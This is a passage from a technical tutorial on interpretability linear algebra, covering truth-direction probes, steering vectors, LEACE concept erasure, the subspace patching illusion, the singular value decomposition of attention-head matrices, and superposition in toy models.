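In a real model nobody knows f1, so researchers estimate it from activations collected on texts with and without the feature. One method subtracts the average activation without the feature from the average with it. Another is logistic regression, which searches for the weights that best predict the labels. Marks and Tegmark (2023), in *The Geometry of Truth*, explain why the two methods can give different directions. Suppose true statements contain f1, and all statements contain varying amounts of f2, regardless of whether they are true. On average the f2 part is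 the same for both groups, so the difference of means is f1. Logistic regression finds a direction tilted away from f2, toward r, because f2 would otherwise disturb its predictions.

Multiplying the difference of means by Σ⁻¹, the inverse of the covariance matrix of activations within each group, makes it a better probe. Suppose the amount of f2 has variance 1 and noise adds variance 0.1 in every direction. Then Σ is [[0.46, 0.48], [0.48, 0.74]], and multiplying (1, 0) by its inverse gives a vector along (1, −0.65). As the noise decreases, this direction approaches (1, −0.75). This method is called linear discriminant analysis. Marks and Tegmark apply the correction only when they classify new statements from the dataset that supplied the direction. For other datasets, and for steering, they use the uncorrected difference.

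The researchers tested the directions on Meta's Llama 2 models. They took a truth direction from statements such as "The city of [city] is in [country]" and tried it on statements about the meanings of Spanish words. Each prompt contained two labeled examples and a new statement for the model to label "TRUE" or "FALSE". As the model processed the end of the new statement, they added the direction if the statement was false and subtracted it if it was true. On their scale, 0 means no effect, and 1 means the model treated a false statement as true with the same confidence as an actual true one, or the reverse.

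In the 13-billion-parameter model, the logistic regression direction scored 0.13 for making false statements seem true and 0.19 for the reverse. The difference of means scored 0.77 and 0.90, though both kinds of probe classified the Spanish statements about equally well. The gap was much smaller in the 70-billion-parameter model, where logistic regression scored 0.55 and 0.99 and the difference of means scored 0.58 and 0.89. The difference of means is therefore not always better, although it scored higher in seven of the eight conditions tested.

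One of Marks and Tegmark's results makes it less clear that they had found a direction for "truth". They also took the difference of means between text ending in a likely word and text ending in an unlikely one, where none of the text had anything to do with facts. This direction scored 0.70 and 0.54 in the smaller model. They suggest that it worked because likelihood and truth are strongly correlated (0.95) in the Spanish statements. A direction can therefore steer a model well without representing the feature the researcher had in mind.

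Negation exposes a similar ambiguity in probes. Researchers often score a probe by its *AUROC*, the chance that a random example with the feature gets a higher reading than a random example without it. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect probe gives 1. According to *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* (2026), probes trained on plain factual statements are nearly perfect from layer 4 onward. But on statements with "not", the same probes score close to 0 in layers 4 to 10, which means they give almost every false statement a higher reading than the true ones. This reversal disappears in the middle layers. Marks and Tegmark suggest that such reversals may happen because the direction in early layers represents how closely two things are associated, such as Paris and France. That association is strong in both "Paris is in France", which is true, and "Paris is not in France", which is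 false.

### Detection and steering compared

In *AxBench*, Wu, Arora and colleagues (2025) ran a much larger comparison, using 500 concepts, two of Google's Gemma 2 models and 144 training examples per concept. For detection, they measured AUROC on new texts. For steering, they had a language model give each steered answer three grades from 0 to 2, for containing the concept, following the user's instruction and being fluent. They combined the grades with a harmonic mean, which is 0 if any grade is 0, so an incoherent answer scores 0 even if it contains the concept.

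| Method | Detection (AUROC) | Steering (0 to 2) |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 0.929 | 0.894 |
| One direction trained for both tasks | 0.938 | 0.543 |
| Difference of means | 0.942 | 0.239 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.695 | 0.165 |
| Linear probe | 0.940 | 0.098 |

The linear probe detected concepts as well as the difference of means did, but its steering score was less than half as high. Both steered far worse than a prompt asking the model to include the concept. Among the methods that work on activations, the direction trained for both detection and steering did best, which suggests that detection data alone isn't enough to determine a good steering vector.

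The sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite activations as sums of a few vectors from a large learned dictionary. Its poor result was partly due to bad labels for these vectors. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) used tagged forum posts to choose and label the vectors. Steering then worked nearly as well as LoRA, a low-compute form of fine-tuning, but prompting still worked best.

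Prompting isn't always the best way to steer a model, though. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026), a survey, gives results from Gurgurov and others for making Llama 3.1 8B answer in one of 32 languages. Out of 100, the difference of means scored 84.5, English prompts 67.7, and a linear probe 48.6. Linear discriminant analysis, which gives a covariance-corrected direction meant for reading, scored lowest of the four at 23.6.

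In such comparisons, a direction may do better only because it disturbs the model more. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, controlled for this by choosing each direction's strength so that all of them changed the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. They also tested a range of directions by varying λ in (Σ + λI)⁻¹d, where d is the difference of means and I is the identity matrix. In the example with f1 and f2, λ = 0 gives the direction (1, −0.65), λ = 1 gives about (1, −0.28), and a very large λ gives (1, 0).

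The experiments covered truthfulness and sentiment in a Llama, a Qwen and a Gemma model. In 59 of 60 combinations of layer, model and concept, the best direction for steering was closer to the difference of means than the best direction for probing was. For sentiment, steering along an intermediate direction had an effect 27% to 56% stronger than steering along the difference of means itself, but this gain shrank or disappeared when the researchers used matching texts for probing and steering.

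Overlapping features are probably not the only reason probes steer badly. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) first identified the directions in activation space that most affect later layers, then trained probes that could use only those directions. Median accuracy fell from 93.8% to 90.4%, but steering improved substantially, especially in the early and middle layers. An ordinary probe apparently puts much of its weight on directions that predict the feature but hardly affect later layers.

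### Erasing a concept

Removing a feature is another way to test whether a model uses it. If the model's behavior changes, the model probably relied on the feature. This inference is sound only if the edit removes all of the feature and little else.

In *LEACE*, Belrose, Schneider-Joseph and colleagues (2023) made both requirements precise for linear probes. They proved that linear classifiers can do no better than a constant guess if and only if every class has the same mean activation. Equal means are enough because a linear classifier's average output for a class depends only on that class's mean, and under the usual convex loss functions, variation around that average can't lower the expected loss. So when the means are equal, no linear classifier can do better than one that always gives the same output.

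To stop linear classifiers from detecting a feature, a map must send d, the difference between the class means, to zero. Many maps do this, so Belrose and colleagues chose the one that changes activations least on average. For a feature that is either present or absent, their formula is x − (r · (x − μ))d, where μ is the overall mean and r is Σ⁻¹d, scaled so that r · d = 1. This is an oblique projection that reads the feature with r and subtracts along d. In the example with f1 and f2, r is (1, −0.65), and with less noise the map approaches the projection that spared f2 completely. According to *MidSteer* (2026), the ordinary formula x − (u · x)u is the special case in which activations have a mean of zero and vary equally in all directions.

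The choice of projection can change the conclusion of an experiment. Belrose and colleagues erased parts of speech, such as noun and verb, from the input to every layer of several language models. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA had an error of 0.69 bits per byte of text, both normally and when they removed the same number of random dimensions. LEACE raised the error to 1.73. An older method that doesn't adjust for correlations between features raised it to 3.24, worse than the 2.90 from guessing words by their frequency alone. Both results show that the model relies on parts of speech, but the older method exaggerates how much.

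They also erased part-of-speech information from BERT one layer at a time. Erasing it at layer 11 did the most damage, although linear probes detect parts of speech best in earlier layers. So a model does not necessarily depend most on a feature at the layer where the feature is easiest to read.

LEACE's guarantee covers only linear classifiers. Suppose an activation is −1 or 1, equally often, when a feature is present, and 0 when it is absent. Both means are 0, so LEACE removes nothing, but squaring the activation reveals the feature perfectly. An MLP layer could do something similar. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that even a linear reading can keep some information, because AUROC measures ranking, not expected loss. If the readings are 1, 1, 1 and −3 with the feature and always 0 without it, the means are equal, but the AUROC is 0.75.

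### The subspace patching illusion

*Activation patching* tests whether part of a model carries some information. Researchers save an activation while the model processes one text and insert it while the model processes another. If they save the activation from "The Eiffel Tower is in" and the model completes "The Colosseum is in" with "Paris", that activation probably matters for recalling locations. To test a single direction v of length 1, they replace only the activation's projection onto v. The activation x becomes x + (v · x′ − v · x)v, where x′ is the saved activation.

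Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* that this can succeed with a direction the model doesn't use. Their smallest example is a network that copies a number x. It computes three hidden values, (x, 0, x), and outputs their dot product with (0, 2, 1). The third value carries x to the output, and the first has no effect on the output. The second is dormant, meaning that it would affect the output if it changed, but it is always 0.

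Take v = (1, 1, 0)/√2, which combines the ignored value with the dormant one, and patch from the input 5 into the input 1:

1. The hidden values are (5, 0, 5) for the input 5 and (1, 0, 1) for the input 1.
2. Their shadows on v differ by 4/√2, so the patch adds 4/√2 × v = (2, 2, 0).
3. The hidden values become (3, 2, 1), and the output is 2 × 2 + 1 × 1 = 5.

The network behaves as if its input were 5, although the patch did not change the value that carries the input. The ignored part of v supplied the difference between the two inputs, and the dormant part let that difference affect the output.

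MLP layers have room for many such directions. In GPT-2 small, each MLP layer has 3,072 hidden values, which the next matrix maps to 768. That matrix's null space therefore has at least 2,304 dimensions, and changes within it have no effect on anything later.

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion with unfinished sentences that name two people, such as Mary and John, and then describe John giving something to the other person. The right next word is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads pass along the position of the repeated name and that the MLP in layer 8 contributes little. The researchers trained a direction in this MLP, and another in the residual stream just after it, to make the model answer as if the names had come in the other order. They measured how much patching along each direction reduced the logit gap between "Mary" and "John". A 100% reduction closes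 the gap, and a larger one makes the model prefer the wrong name.

| What they patched | MLP, layer 8 | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| The direction without its ignored part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| The whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

Later layers don't ignore any part of the residual stream completely, so for that column they removed the part that three important attention heads can't read. The residual stream direction passes both checks. The MLP direction loses most of its effect without its ignored part, and copying the entire MLP activation doesn't help at all. This last result is the most convincing, because copying the whole layer should have had an effect if the layer normally carried the position of the names.

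Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern for facts in the larger GPT-2 XL. They think it explains why researchers can edit a fact by changing the weights of a layer that doesn't seem to store it.

### The reply

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object to the word "illusion". They argue that even a direction the model uses can have a part that later layers ignore, because activations can naturally vary in ways that those layers ignore. Their example is the copying network's third value, (0, 0, 1), which everyone agrees carries the number. It splits into an ignored part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a remainder, (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching with the remainder alone changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5, so the true direction keeps only 20% of its effect and fails the test.

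This figure depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. The patching formula requires a vector of length 1, and rescaling the remainder to that length restores the full effect. But the remainder of the misleading direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 points the same way, so it also passes the test when rescaled. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, more than the true one. The test can't identify the true direction in this network either way, which supports the general objection. It should be more informative in GPT-2, where the MLP writes 768 numbers instead of one.

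Wu, Geiger and colleagues also find the experimental evidence weak. The MLP patch made the model choose the wrong name only 4.2% of the time, which they read as a failure to find anything. They argue that a logit measure can exaggerate, since a fall in the probability of the right name from 50.5% to 50.25% would count as an effect of roughly 50%. They also object that in the experiments on facts, Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on a single pair of facts, so it may work for no others. That criticism doesn't apply to the sentences about Mary and John, where Makelov and colleagues tested on new names and templates. Makelov and colleagues had already defended the logit measure, arguing that several components usually share a signal and that three with an effect this large would together change the answer.

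One of Makelov's results makes it hard to believe another possible reading, that the MLP does represent the position of the names, but in two directions that normally cancel out. When the researchers replaced the MLP's weights with random numbers, they found a direction with an even stronger effect, and there is no reason to expect random weights to represent names.

Later papers treat the problem as a general risk of training a direction to change behavior. According to *Parasite Features* (2026), spurious directions can pass the standard check of whether an intervention has the predicted effect. Looking for unusually large activations won't necessarily catch them because, as *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) notes, the edit is never longer than the difference between the two original activations. A more useful warning sign is a direction with a larger effect than the whole activation. The MLP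 direction shows this clearly. The residual stream direction that Makelov and colleagues consider faithful shows it to a lesser degree, with an effect of 140.7% against 123.6% for the whole activation. The excess may be harmless if other parts of the activation push the answer the other way. The better evidence for that direction is its cosine similarity of 0.78 with the direction to which the three attention heads are most sensitive, which the researchers computed separately, using the model's weights.

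## Matrices in a transformer: composition, rank and the missing singular value decomposition

Probes and steering vectors are single directions, but each attention head has four weight matrices, which act on many directions. In GPT-2 small, a head's query, key and value matrices each turn the 768 coordinates of the residual stream into 64 numbers, and its output matrix turns 64 numbers back into 768. Sanderson covers such nonsquare matrices in Chapter 8, and the ideas in his chapters on composition and null space explain which information a head can move. But 3Blue1Brown's chapter list includes neither bilinear forms, which describe how a head computes its attention scores, nor the singular value decomposition (SVD), which shows which directions a matrix stretches most.

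### What a head can copy

When a head attends to an earlier position, its value matrix W_V compresses the vector there to 64 numbers. Its output matrix W_O expands these to 768, and the head adds the result to the stream at the current position. Between these two steps the head averages over positions, but averaging doesn't mix coordinates, so the two matrices still combine into one linear map, W_O W_V, as in Chapter 4. Elhage and colleagues study this product, the *OV matrix*, instead of its factors. They write that running a model with the product would be "horribly inefficient", but it is easier to interpret. The 64 numbers in the middle are partly arbitrary, since doubling W_V and halving W_O changes them without changing the product.

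Take a stream with three coordinates and a head with only one number in the middle. Let W_V be the row (1, 2, 0) and W_O the column (0, 1, 1). From the vector (3, 1, 4), the head reads 3 + 2 = 5 and writes (0, 5, 5). The OV matrix is

[[0, 0, 0], [1, 2, 0], [1, 2, 0]]

The matrix has rank 1 because its column space is the line through (0, 1, 1). Its null space is the plane that contains (2, −1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The head therefore copies information from one input dimension and discards the other two.

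In GPT-2 small, each head's OV matrix is 768 by 768, but it reduces its input to 64 numbers along the way, so its rank is at most 64 and its null space has at least 704 dimensions. The head can't copy information that earlier layers store in that null space, though the information may still affect where the head attends, because separate matrices determine that. The 12 heads in a layer could together read every dimension, since 12 × 64 = 768.

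Multiplying the OV matrix by the token embedding on one side and the unembedding on the other gives a map from tokens to logits. Each entry is the amount by which attending to one token raises the logit of another. With a vocabulary of about 50,000 tokens, the map has about 2.5 billion entries. Elhage and colleagues searched these entries in models with one attention layer and no MLP layers, and found an explanation for some odd mistakes. For example, a head that attends to "keep" might raise the logits of both "mind" and "bay", which helps the model produce "keep … in mind" and "keep … at bay". But what the head writes depends only on the token it attends to, so it also has to make "keep … in bay" and "keep … at mind" more likely.

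### Where a head attends

Sanderson explains attention in a later series on neural networks, in a lesson that Sanderson and Sun (2024), in *Attention in transformers, step-by-step*, also present as text. If x is the vector at the current position and y the vector at an earlier one, the query is W_Q x and the key is W_K y. Apart from a fixed scaling, the attention score is

(W_Q x) · (W_K y) = xᵀ W_Qᵀ W_K y

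The product W_Qᵀ W_K is the *QK matrix*. In GPT-2 small it is also 768 by 768 with a rank of at most 64, but it defines a *bilinear form* rather than a map from the stream to itself. A bilinear form takes two vectors and returns one number, and it is linear in each vector when the other is held fixed. The ordinary dot product is the bilinear form whose matrix is the identity.

Unlike a dot product, a bilinear form can depend on the order of its inputs. Suppose the first coordinate of the stream records how much a token is a pronoun and the second how much it is a name. The matrix [[0, 1], [0, 0]] multiplies the first coordinate of x by the second coordinate of y, so pronouns attend to names but names don't attend to pronouns. For x = (2, 1) and y = (1, 3), the score is 2 × 3 = 6, and swapping x and y gives 1 × 1 = 1. The score of (2, −1) with itself is 2 × (−1) = −2, whereas the inner product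 of a vector with itself is never negative.

A bilinear form also needs a different change-of-basis rule. If the columns of A are the new basis vectors, a linear map M becomes A⁻¹MA, as Sanderson teaches, but a bilinear form M becomes AᵀMA. When M is the identity, this gives AᵀA, the Gram matrix that corrects Jennifer's dot product. Her Gram matrix has eigenvalues of about 5.3 and 1.7, while the identity's are both 1, although both matrices describe the same dot product. The eigenvalues of a QK matrix therefore depend on the basis, unlike those of an OV matrix.

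### Heads that read from other heads

A later head can read what an earlier head wrote to the residual stream. Elhage and colleagues distinguish three cases, depending on whether the later head uses this information in its queries, its keys or its values. If it uses it in its values, the two OV matrices multiply, and the pair behaves like one additional "virtual" head. In the other two cases, the earlier head affects where the later one attends.

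Composition through keys explains how *induction heads* continue repeated text. In "the cat sat and the cat", one head has already recorded at each position which token came just before, so the position of "sat" contains the information that the previous token was "cat". At the second "cat", the induction head's query matches the key at "sat", which encodes that information. The head then attends to "sat" and raises the logit of "sat" as the next token.

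To measure how strongly two heads are connected, Elhage and colleagues multiply the relevant matrices and divide the *Frobenius norm* of the product (the square root of the sum of its squared entries) by the norms of both factors. The toy head above writes along (0, 1, 1). If a later head's values use the reading vector (0, 1, −1), the dot product of the two vectors is 0, and so is the score. If they use (0, 1, 0), the score is about 0.71, the cosine of the angle between the two directions.

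### Eigenvalues and copying

Many heads in the one-layer models raise the logit of whatever token they attend to. Elhage and colleagues looked for such copying heads automatically, using the eigenvalues of the map from tokens to logits. Suppose attending to "he" raises the logit of "he" by 2 and lowers that of "she" by 1, and attending to "she" does the reverse. The matrix for this head, [[2, −1], [−1, 2]], has eigenvectors (1, 1) with eigenvalue 1 and (1, −1) with eigenvalue 3. Both eigenvalues are positive, so each of these combinations of tokens raises its own logits. A head that swapped the two words would have the matrix [[0, 1], [1, 0]], with eigenvalues 1 and −1.

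A random matrix should have about as many positive as negative eigenvalues, and many complex ones. In one of the one-layer models, 10 of the 12 heads had mostly positive eigenvalues, matching what the researchers saw in the individual entries. Learners still use this eigenvalue test as an exercise. *An induction head in disguise*, a forum post, applies it to every head of a small transformer.

The test requires inputs and outputs in the same space, because the equation Mv = λv compares a vector with its image. W_V, which turns 768 numbers into 64, therefore has no eigenvalues. The OV matrix has eigenvalues, but they may not reveal copying, because the vector that embeds "cat" may differ from the vector that raises the logit of "cat", and a copying head has to turn the first into the second. Including the embedding and unembedding in the matrix product solves this, since the inputs and outputs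 then both have one entry per token.

Elhage and colleagues call positive eigenvalues strong evidence of copying but not proof. If the eigenvectors are not perpendicular, a matrix can have only positive eigenvalues and still make a token less likely to repeat. The matrix [[−1, −3], [2, 4]] has eigenvalues 1 and 2, yet attending to the first token lowers that token's own logit by 1. The eigenvalues add up to the sum of the diagonal entries, here −1 + 4 = 3, so positive eigenvalues show that tokens raise their own logits on average. The researchers were also unsure how to define copying. In slightly larger models, they saw heads that copy a mixture of gender, number and tense instead of whole words.

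### The singular value decomposition

A matrix can also stretch a vector by much more than any of its eigenvalues. The shear [[1, 10], [0, 1]] leaves (1, 0) in place and sends (0, 1) to (10, 1). Both of its eigenvalues are 1, and its only eigenvectors lie along (1, 0), but it makes (0, 1) about ten times longer.

The SVD finds perpendicular input directions that a matrix M sends to perpendicular output directions. The two sets of directions may differ, whereas an eigenvector has to stay on its own line, which is too strict a condition for this purpose. For each i, the SVD gives a unit input vector vᵢ (a *right singular vector*), a unit output vector uᵢ (a *left singular vector*) and a nonnegative number σᵢ (a *singular value*) such that Mvᵢ = σᵢuᵢ. In matrix form, M = UΣVᵀ. Here Vᵀ rotates or reflects the inputs so that the vᵢ line up with the axes, Σ scales each axis by σᵢ, and U rotates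 or reflects the result so that the axes line up with the uᵢ. Every matrix has an SVD, including nonsquare ones.

For the shear, the rounded values are:

| | Input direction | Singular value | Output direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | (0.10, 0.995) | 10.1 | (0.995, 0.10) |
| Second | (0.995, −0.10) | 0.099 | (0.10, −0.995) |

The first row shows the tenfold stretch that the eigenvalues hide. The second shows an equally strong shrinkage in another direction.

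The same decomposition can be written as a sum, M = σ₁u₁v₁ᵀ + σ₂u₂v₂ᵀ + …. Each term reads the input with vᵢ, multiplies the reading by σᵢ, and writes the result along uᵢ, like the toy head with one number in the middle. An OV matrix in GPT-2 small is a sum of at most 64 such terms. *From Weights to Concepts* (2026) describes the heads of CLIP, a model of images and text, in this way, but it uses row vectors, so its left singular vectors read the input. In a QK matrix, one set of singular vectors reads the current token and the other reads the earlier token.

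The SVD relies on lengths and right angles, so it has the same problem as Jennifer's grid. If someone measures the first coordinate in units ten times as large, the shear becomes [[1, 1], [0, 1]]. Its eigenvalues are still 1, but its largest singular value falls from 10.1 to about 1.6. Rotating the residual stream doesn't change the singular values, but stretching it unequally does. Analyzing a model's weights with the SVD therefore assumes that the ordinary dot product is a reasonable inner product for the stream.

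Elhage and colleagues once confused eigenvalues with singular values in their own code. For any matrices A and B whose products are square, AB and BA have the same nonzero eigenvalues, so a 50,000 by 50,000 problem can be reduced to a 64 by 64 one. Their library applied the same shortcut to the Frobenius norm, which depends on singular values. With A = [[1, 0], [0, 0]] and B = [[0, 1], [0, 0]], the product AB is [[0, 1], [0, 0]] and BA is zero. Both products have only zero eigenvalues, but their norms are 1 and 0. This error made the published diagram of connections between heads wrong. The corrected version showed that two of the induction heads also relied on a second earlier head, which attends to the last several tokens.

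### Singular vectors as lists of words

The output directions of an OV matrix lie in the residual stream, so the unembedding can turn each one into a score for every token. *Measuring Affinity between Attention-Head Weight Subspaces via the Projection Kernel* (2026) credits this idea to Millidge and Black (2022), who worked mainly on GPT-2 medium and listed the highest-scoring tokens for each singular vector. Many of the lists from later layers had an obvious theme, but random matrices produced no such themes. One head in layer 22 had a singular vector with words for fire at one end and words for ice at the other. Either end can count as positive, because changing the sign of both uᵢ and vᵢ leaves their product unchanged.

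Millidge and Black also found clear themes in MLP weights, but had little success with QK matrices. They suspected that QK matrices handle grammar and position more than meaning. In a prompt that called for the word "fire", deleting the head's "fire" term lowered that word's probability more than deleting other terms did. But deleting a single term rarely changed the model's overall behavior, apparently because several layers do similar work. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* (2025) applies the method to individual heads in GPT-2 and the larger Pythia-6.9B.

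Getting a list of related words from a singular vector doesn't prove that the model uses that exact direction. If two singular values are equal, the matrix doesn't uniquely determine their singular vectors. For [[2, 0], [0, 2]], any two perpendicular directions can be the singular vectors. Changing the two zeros to 0.01 fixes the singular vectors at 45 degrees to the axes, while changing the diagonal to 2.01 and 1.99 instead fixes them along the axes. When two singular values are close, a tiny change in the weights can therefore produce quite different word lists.

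### Channels between heads

In *Talking Heads*, Merullo, Eickhoff and Pavlick (2024) studied whether singular vectors could explain how heads in GPT-2 small work together, using sentences like the ones about Mary and John. Earlier research had found that "inhibition" heads make a later "mover" head ignore the repeated name, so that it copies the other one. Yet the connection score from 2021 was often no higher for these pairs than for random pairs.

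Merullo and colleagues then split each inhibition head's OV matrix into its 64 terms and scored each term separately. In head 6 of layer 8, one term scored five standard deviations above average. Many irrelevant connections had apparently obscured this strong one in the score for the whole matrix. Deleting the highest-scoring term in a single inhibition head usually reduced the mover head's preference for the correct name by 7% to 14%.

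They also patched these directions from one sentence into another, which reduced the logit gap between the names by 97.5% and changed the model's answer 35% of the time. The researchers took the directions from the weights instead of training them to produce the effect, which lowers the risk of the subspace patching illusion. But they found no similar channel for composition through keys, and they started from pairs of heads that earlier work had identified. Their method also doesn't work directly for queries and keys in models that rotate these according to position, because the rotation comes between W_Qᵀ and W_K.

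### One head, several jobs

*Beyond Components* (Ahmad, Joshi and Modi, 2025) decomposes every head and MLP layer of GPT-2 small into singular directions. It gives each direction a weight between 0 and 1, and trains these weights to reproduce the model's predictions with as few directions as possible.

| Task | Directions removed | Predictions that matched the full model |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing the right name | 91% | 77% |
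| Choosing a larger number | 95% | 33% |
| Choosing "he" or "she" | 97% | 86% |

Ahmad and colleagues describe the effect on performance as minimal, which is hard to reconcile with 33% on the number task. The results for names and pronouns are more convincing. On the name task, accuracy fell from 79% to 70%.

Ahmad and colleagues then examined head 6 of layer 9 and found that its singular directions respond to different things. The first responds 20 to 25 times more strongly to the first token of a text than to any other. The 7th separates names from words for actions, such as "gave". The 28th responds strongly to names, often more at a name's first mention than at later ones. The head's usual label, "name mover", describes only part of this behavior. These descriptions are based mostly on which words activate each direction, and the researchers say they haven't fully established what each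 direction causes.

The 28th direction has a relatively small singular value, so a large singular value is a poor guide to importance. A term's effect also depends on the size of the activation's component along its input direction. A singular value of 10 with a component of 0.1 contributes 1, while a singular value of 0.5 with a component of 20 contributes 10. Keeping the directions with the largest singular values reproduced the model's predictions much less well than keeping the learned selection. *Small Singular Values Matter* compares the weights of trained transformers with random matrices and finds signs of learning among both the smallest and largest singular values.

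### When singular vectors match features

Singular vectors are always perpendicular, but features needn't be, so any match between the two is surprising. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026), in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*, offer an explanation for QK matrices. They consider a head that should attend only when one feature is present in the current token and another in the earlier token. They prove that training gives this head a QK matrix with a single term, and that each of its two singular vectors is the direction of one of these features multiplied by the inverse of a matrix that describes how all the features are spread.

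In the example from the section on projection, the features are f1 = (1, 0) and f2 = (0.6, 0.8). A head that detects f1 would have a singular vector along (1, −0.75), which is the reading vector r that responds to f1 without interference from f2. Its cosine similarity with f1 is 0.8. So the singular vectors of a QK matrix are reading vectors, and they match feature directions only when the features are spread evenly.

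In small simulations, the match was usually close. When Franco and colleagues made the features about as uneven as they had estimated for GPT-2, the average cosine similarity stayed above 0.75. During training, the features the head used became perpendicular to the others. Nobody knows the true features in real models, so they tested the explanation indirectly, by checking whether only a few terms account for a head's attention to a particular token. In the heads they examined in Pythia-160M, one to four terms were typically enough. This pattern disappeared when they randomly rotated the singular vectors but kept the singular values. The explanation is less certain when a head needs more features than its 64 dimensions can separate.

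Cho, Yang and colleagues (2026) later applied the method to newer models in *Rethinking Contextualization by Reinterpreting Attention Head Channels*. They studied ten models with up to 32 billion parameters, and used a language model to describe the singular vectors in the smallest Llama 3.2. In one head of layer 11, the second QK term links holiday-related words to earlier mentions of seasonal events. When "pumpkin" follows "Halloween", the head attends to "Halloween" and copies related information to "pumpkin". Setting the second QK term's singular value to zero weakened this attention. Another term in the same head concerns phrases such as "from" followed by a place.

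The automatic descriptions often predicted well which texts would activate a direction, but Cho and colleagues warn that this does not prove the directions are meaningful, because similar tools have produced plausible descriptions of random directions. The effect of deleting a term is better evidence. For MLP weights, *SVD as a Fast Interpretability Method for Transformers* proposes the SVD as a training-free alternative to sparse autoencoders. But the SVD gives no more directions than the matrix's rank, while a sparse autoencoder can learn a much larger dictionary.

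### Which chapters to skip, and what to add

Nanda and Smith list the SVD as a bonus topic, but newcomers who want to study a model's weights need it early. *Six and a half intuitions for SVD* is a free introduction written with transformers in mind.

They can make time for it by skipping some of Sanderson's chapters. The two on cross products have almost no application in a stream with 768 dimensions. Cramer's rule solves a system of equations only if the determinant is not zero, and every OV matrix in GPT-2 small has a determinant of zero because its rank is far below 768. Nonsquare matrices have no determinant at all. Even when a determinant exists, it can be uninformative. The shear above has a determinant of 1 because its tenfold stretch in one direction cancels its tenfold shrinkage in the other. The determinant chapter is still worth watching once, because Sanderson uses determinants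 to compute eigenvalues.

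## More features than dimensions: where the idea of a basis stops working

Singular vectors, like basis vectors, can't outnumber the dimensions of their space. Yet a model with 768 coordinates in its residual stream probably has to represent far more than 768 properties of its input, since it stores information about many thousands of people, places and words. The leading explanation is *superposition*, in which a network represents features as directions that are not all at right angles. These directions then form an *overcomplete* set, meaning they span the space but outnumber its dimensions.

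With an overcomplete set, coordinates are no longer unique. Suppose three features have the directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (1, 1). The activation (2, 2) could be the third feature at strength 2, the first two at strength 2 each, or all three at strength 1. The method from Sanderson's change of basis lesson can't determine which, because the matrix with these three columns isn't square and has no inverse. In superposition, the assumption that few features are present at once rules out most of the possible answers.

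### A network with known features

Nobody knows the true features of a language model. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, therefore trained small networks on artificial data whose features they had chosen themselves. Each input x is a list of n feature strengths. A strength is 0 with probability S, called the *sparsity*, and otherwise a random number between 0 and 1. The network compresses the list to a vector h with only m coordinates, then tries to recover it:

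h = Wx

x′ = ReLU(Wᵀh + b) = ReLU(WᵀWx + b)

The columns of W are the feature directions. WᵀW is their Gram matrix, so each entry off the diagonal is the dot product of two different directions. These entries cause *interference*, the false reading of one feature when another is present. The bias b contains one learned number for each feature. Training minimizes the squared error (xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², weighted by each feature's *importance* and summed over all features.

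Without the ReLU, the best network gives perpendicular directions to the m most important features and ignores the rest, however sparse the features are. With the ReLU, the number of features stored depends on sparsity. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were always present, the network stored only two of them. At 80% sparsity, it stored four, in two pairs of opposite directions, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon.

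The ReLU makes this possible because it turns negative numbers into zero. If only one feature is present and a second has the opposite direction, the false reading of the second is negative, so the ReLU sets it to zero. A negative bias can push small positive readings below zero, so the ReLU removes them too. A linear network has no such filter, so the interference from an extra feature always outweighs its benefit.

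### When superposition pays

The smallest case has two features and one dimension. The network can store only the first feature, with W = (1, 0), only the second, with W = (0, 1), or both in opposite directions, with W = (1, −1). In the last arrangement, if only the first feature is present, at strength 0.8, then h = 0.8. The outputs are ReLU(0.8) = 0.8 and ReLU(−0.8) = 0, which match the input. If the second feature is also present, at strength 0.3, then h = 0.5 and the outputs are 0.5 and 0 instead of 0.8 and 0.3.

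Suppose the two features are equally important and each is present with probability p. Without a bias, the opposite arrangement makes errors only when both features are present, and its average loss is p²/3. Dropping the second feature and always outputting its average value gives an average loss of p/3 − p²/4. For p = 0.1 the losses are 0.003 and 0.031, so superposition's loss is about nine times smaller. For p = 1 they are 0.33 and 0.08, so dropping the second feature is better.

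The two losses are equal at p = 4/7. When features become rarer than this, the best of the three arrangements changes, and the second feature's weight jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a *phase change*. The threshold depends on importance. If the second feature is only a tenth as important as the first, superposition gives the lower loss only when p is below 0.16, because above that the minor feature interferes with the major one too often. In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind found an exact solution for the case without a bias and showed that some of the changes are gradual. He also found that two common, important features can share a single direction.

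### Five features in a plane

In the pentagon, five unit vectors point 72 degrees apart. The dot product of two neighbors is cos 72° = 0.309, and that of two vectors that are not neighbors is cos 144° = −0.809. Numbering the features f1 to f5 around the pentagon gives these readings before the bias and the ReLU:

| Present at strength 1 | f1 | f2 | f3 | f4 | f5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 1 | 0.309 | −0.809 | −0.809 | 0.309 |
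| f1 and f2 | 1.309 | 1.309 | −0.5 | −1.618 | −0.5 |
| f1 and f3 | 0.191 | 0.618 | 0.191 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

Adding a bias of −0.309 and then applying ReLU changes the false readings in the first row to 0, but it also lowers f1's reading to 0.691. The network can restore that reading to 1 by making its vectors longer. If their squared length is 1.447 and the bias is −0.447, f1 reads 1.447 − 0.447 = 1, while its neighbors read 0.447 − 0.447 = 0. This is exact only when f1 is at full strength; at strength 0.5, it reads 0.28 instead of 0.5.

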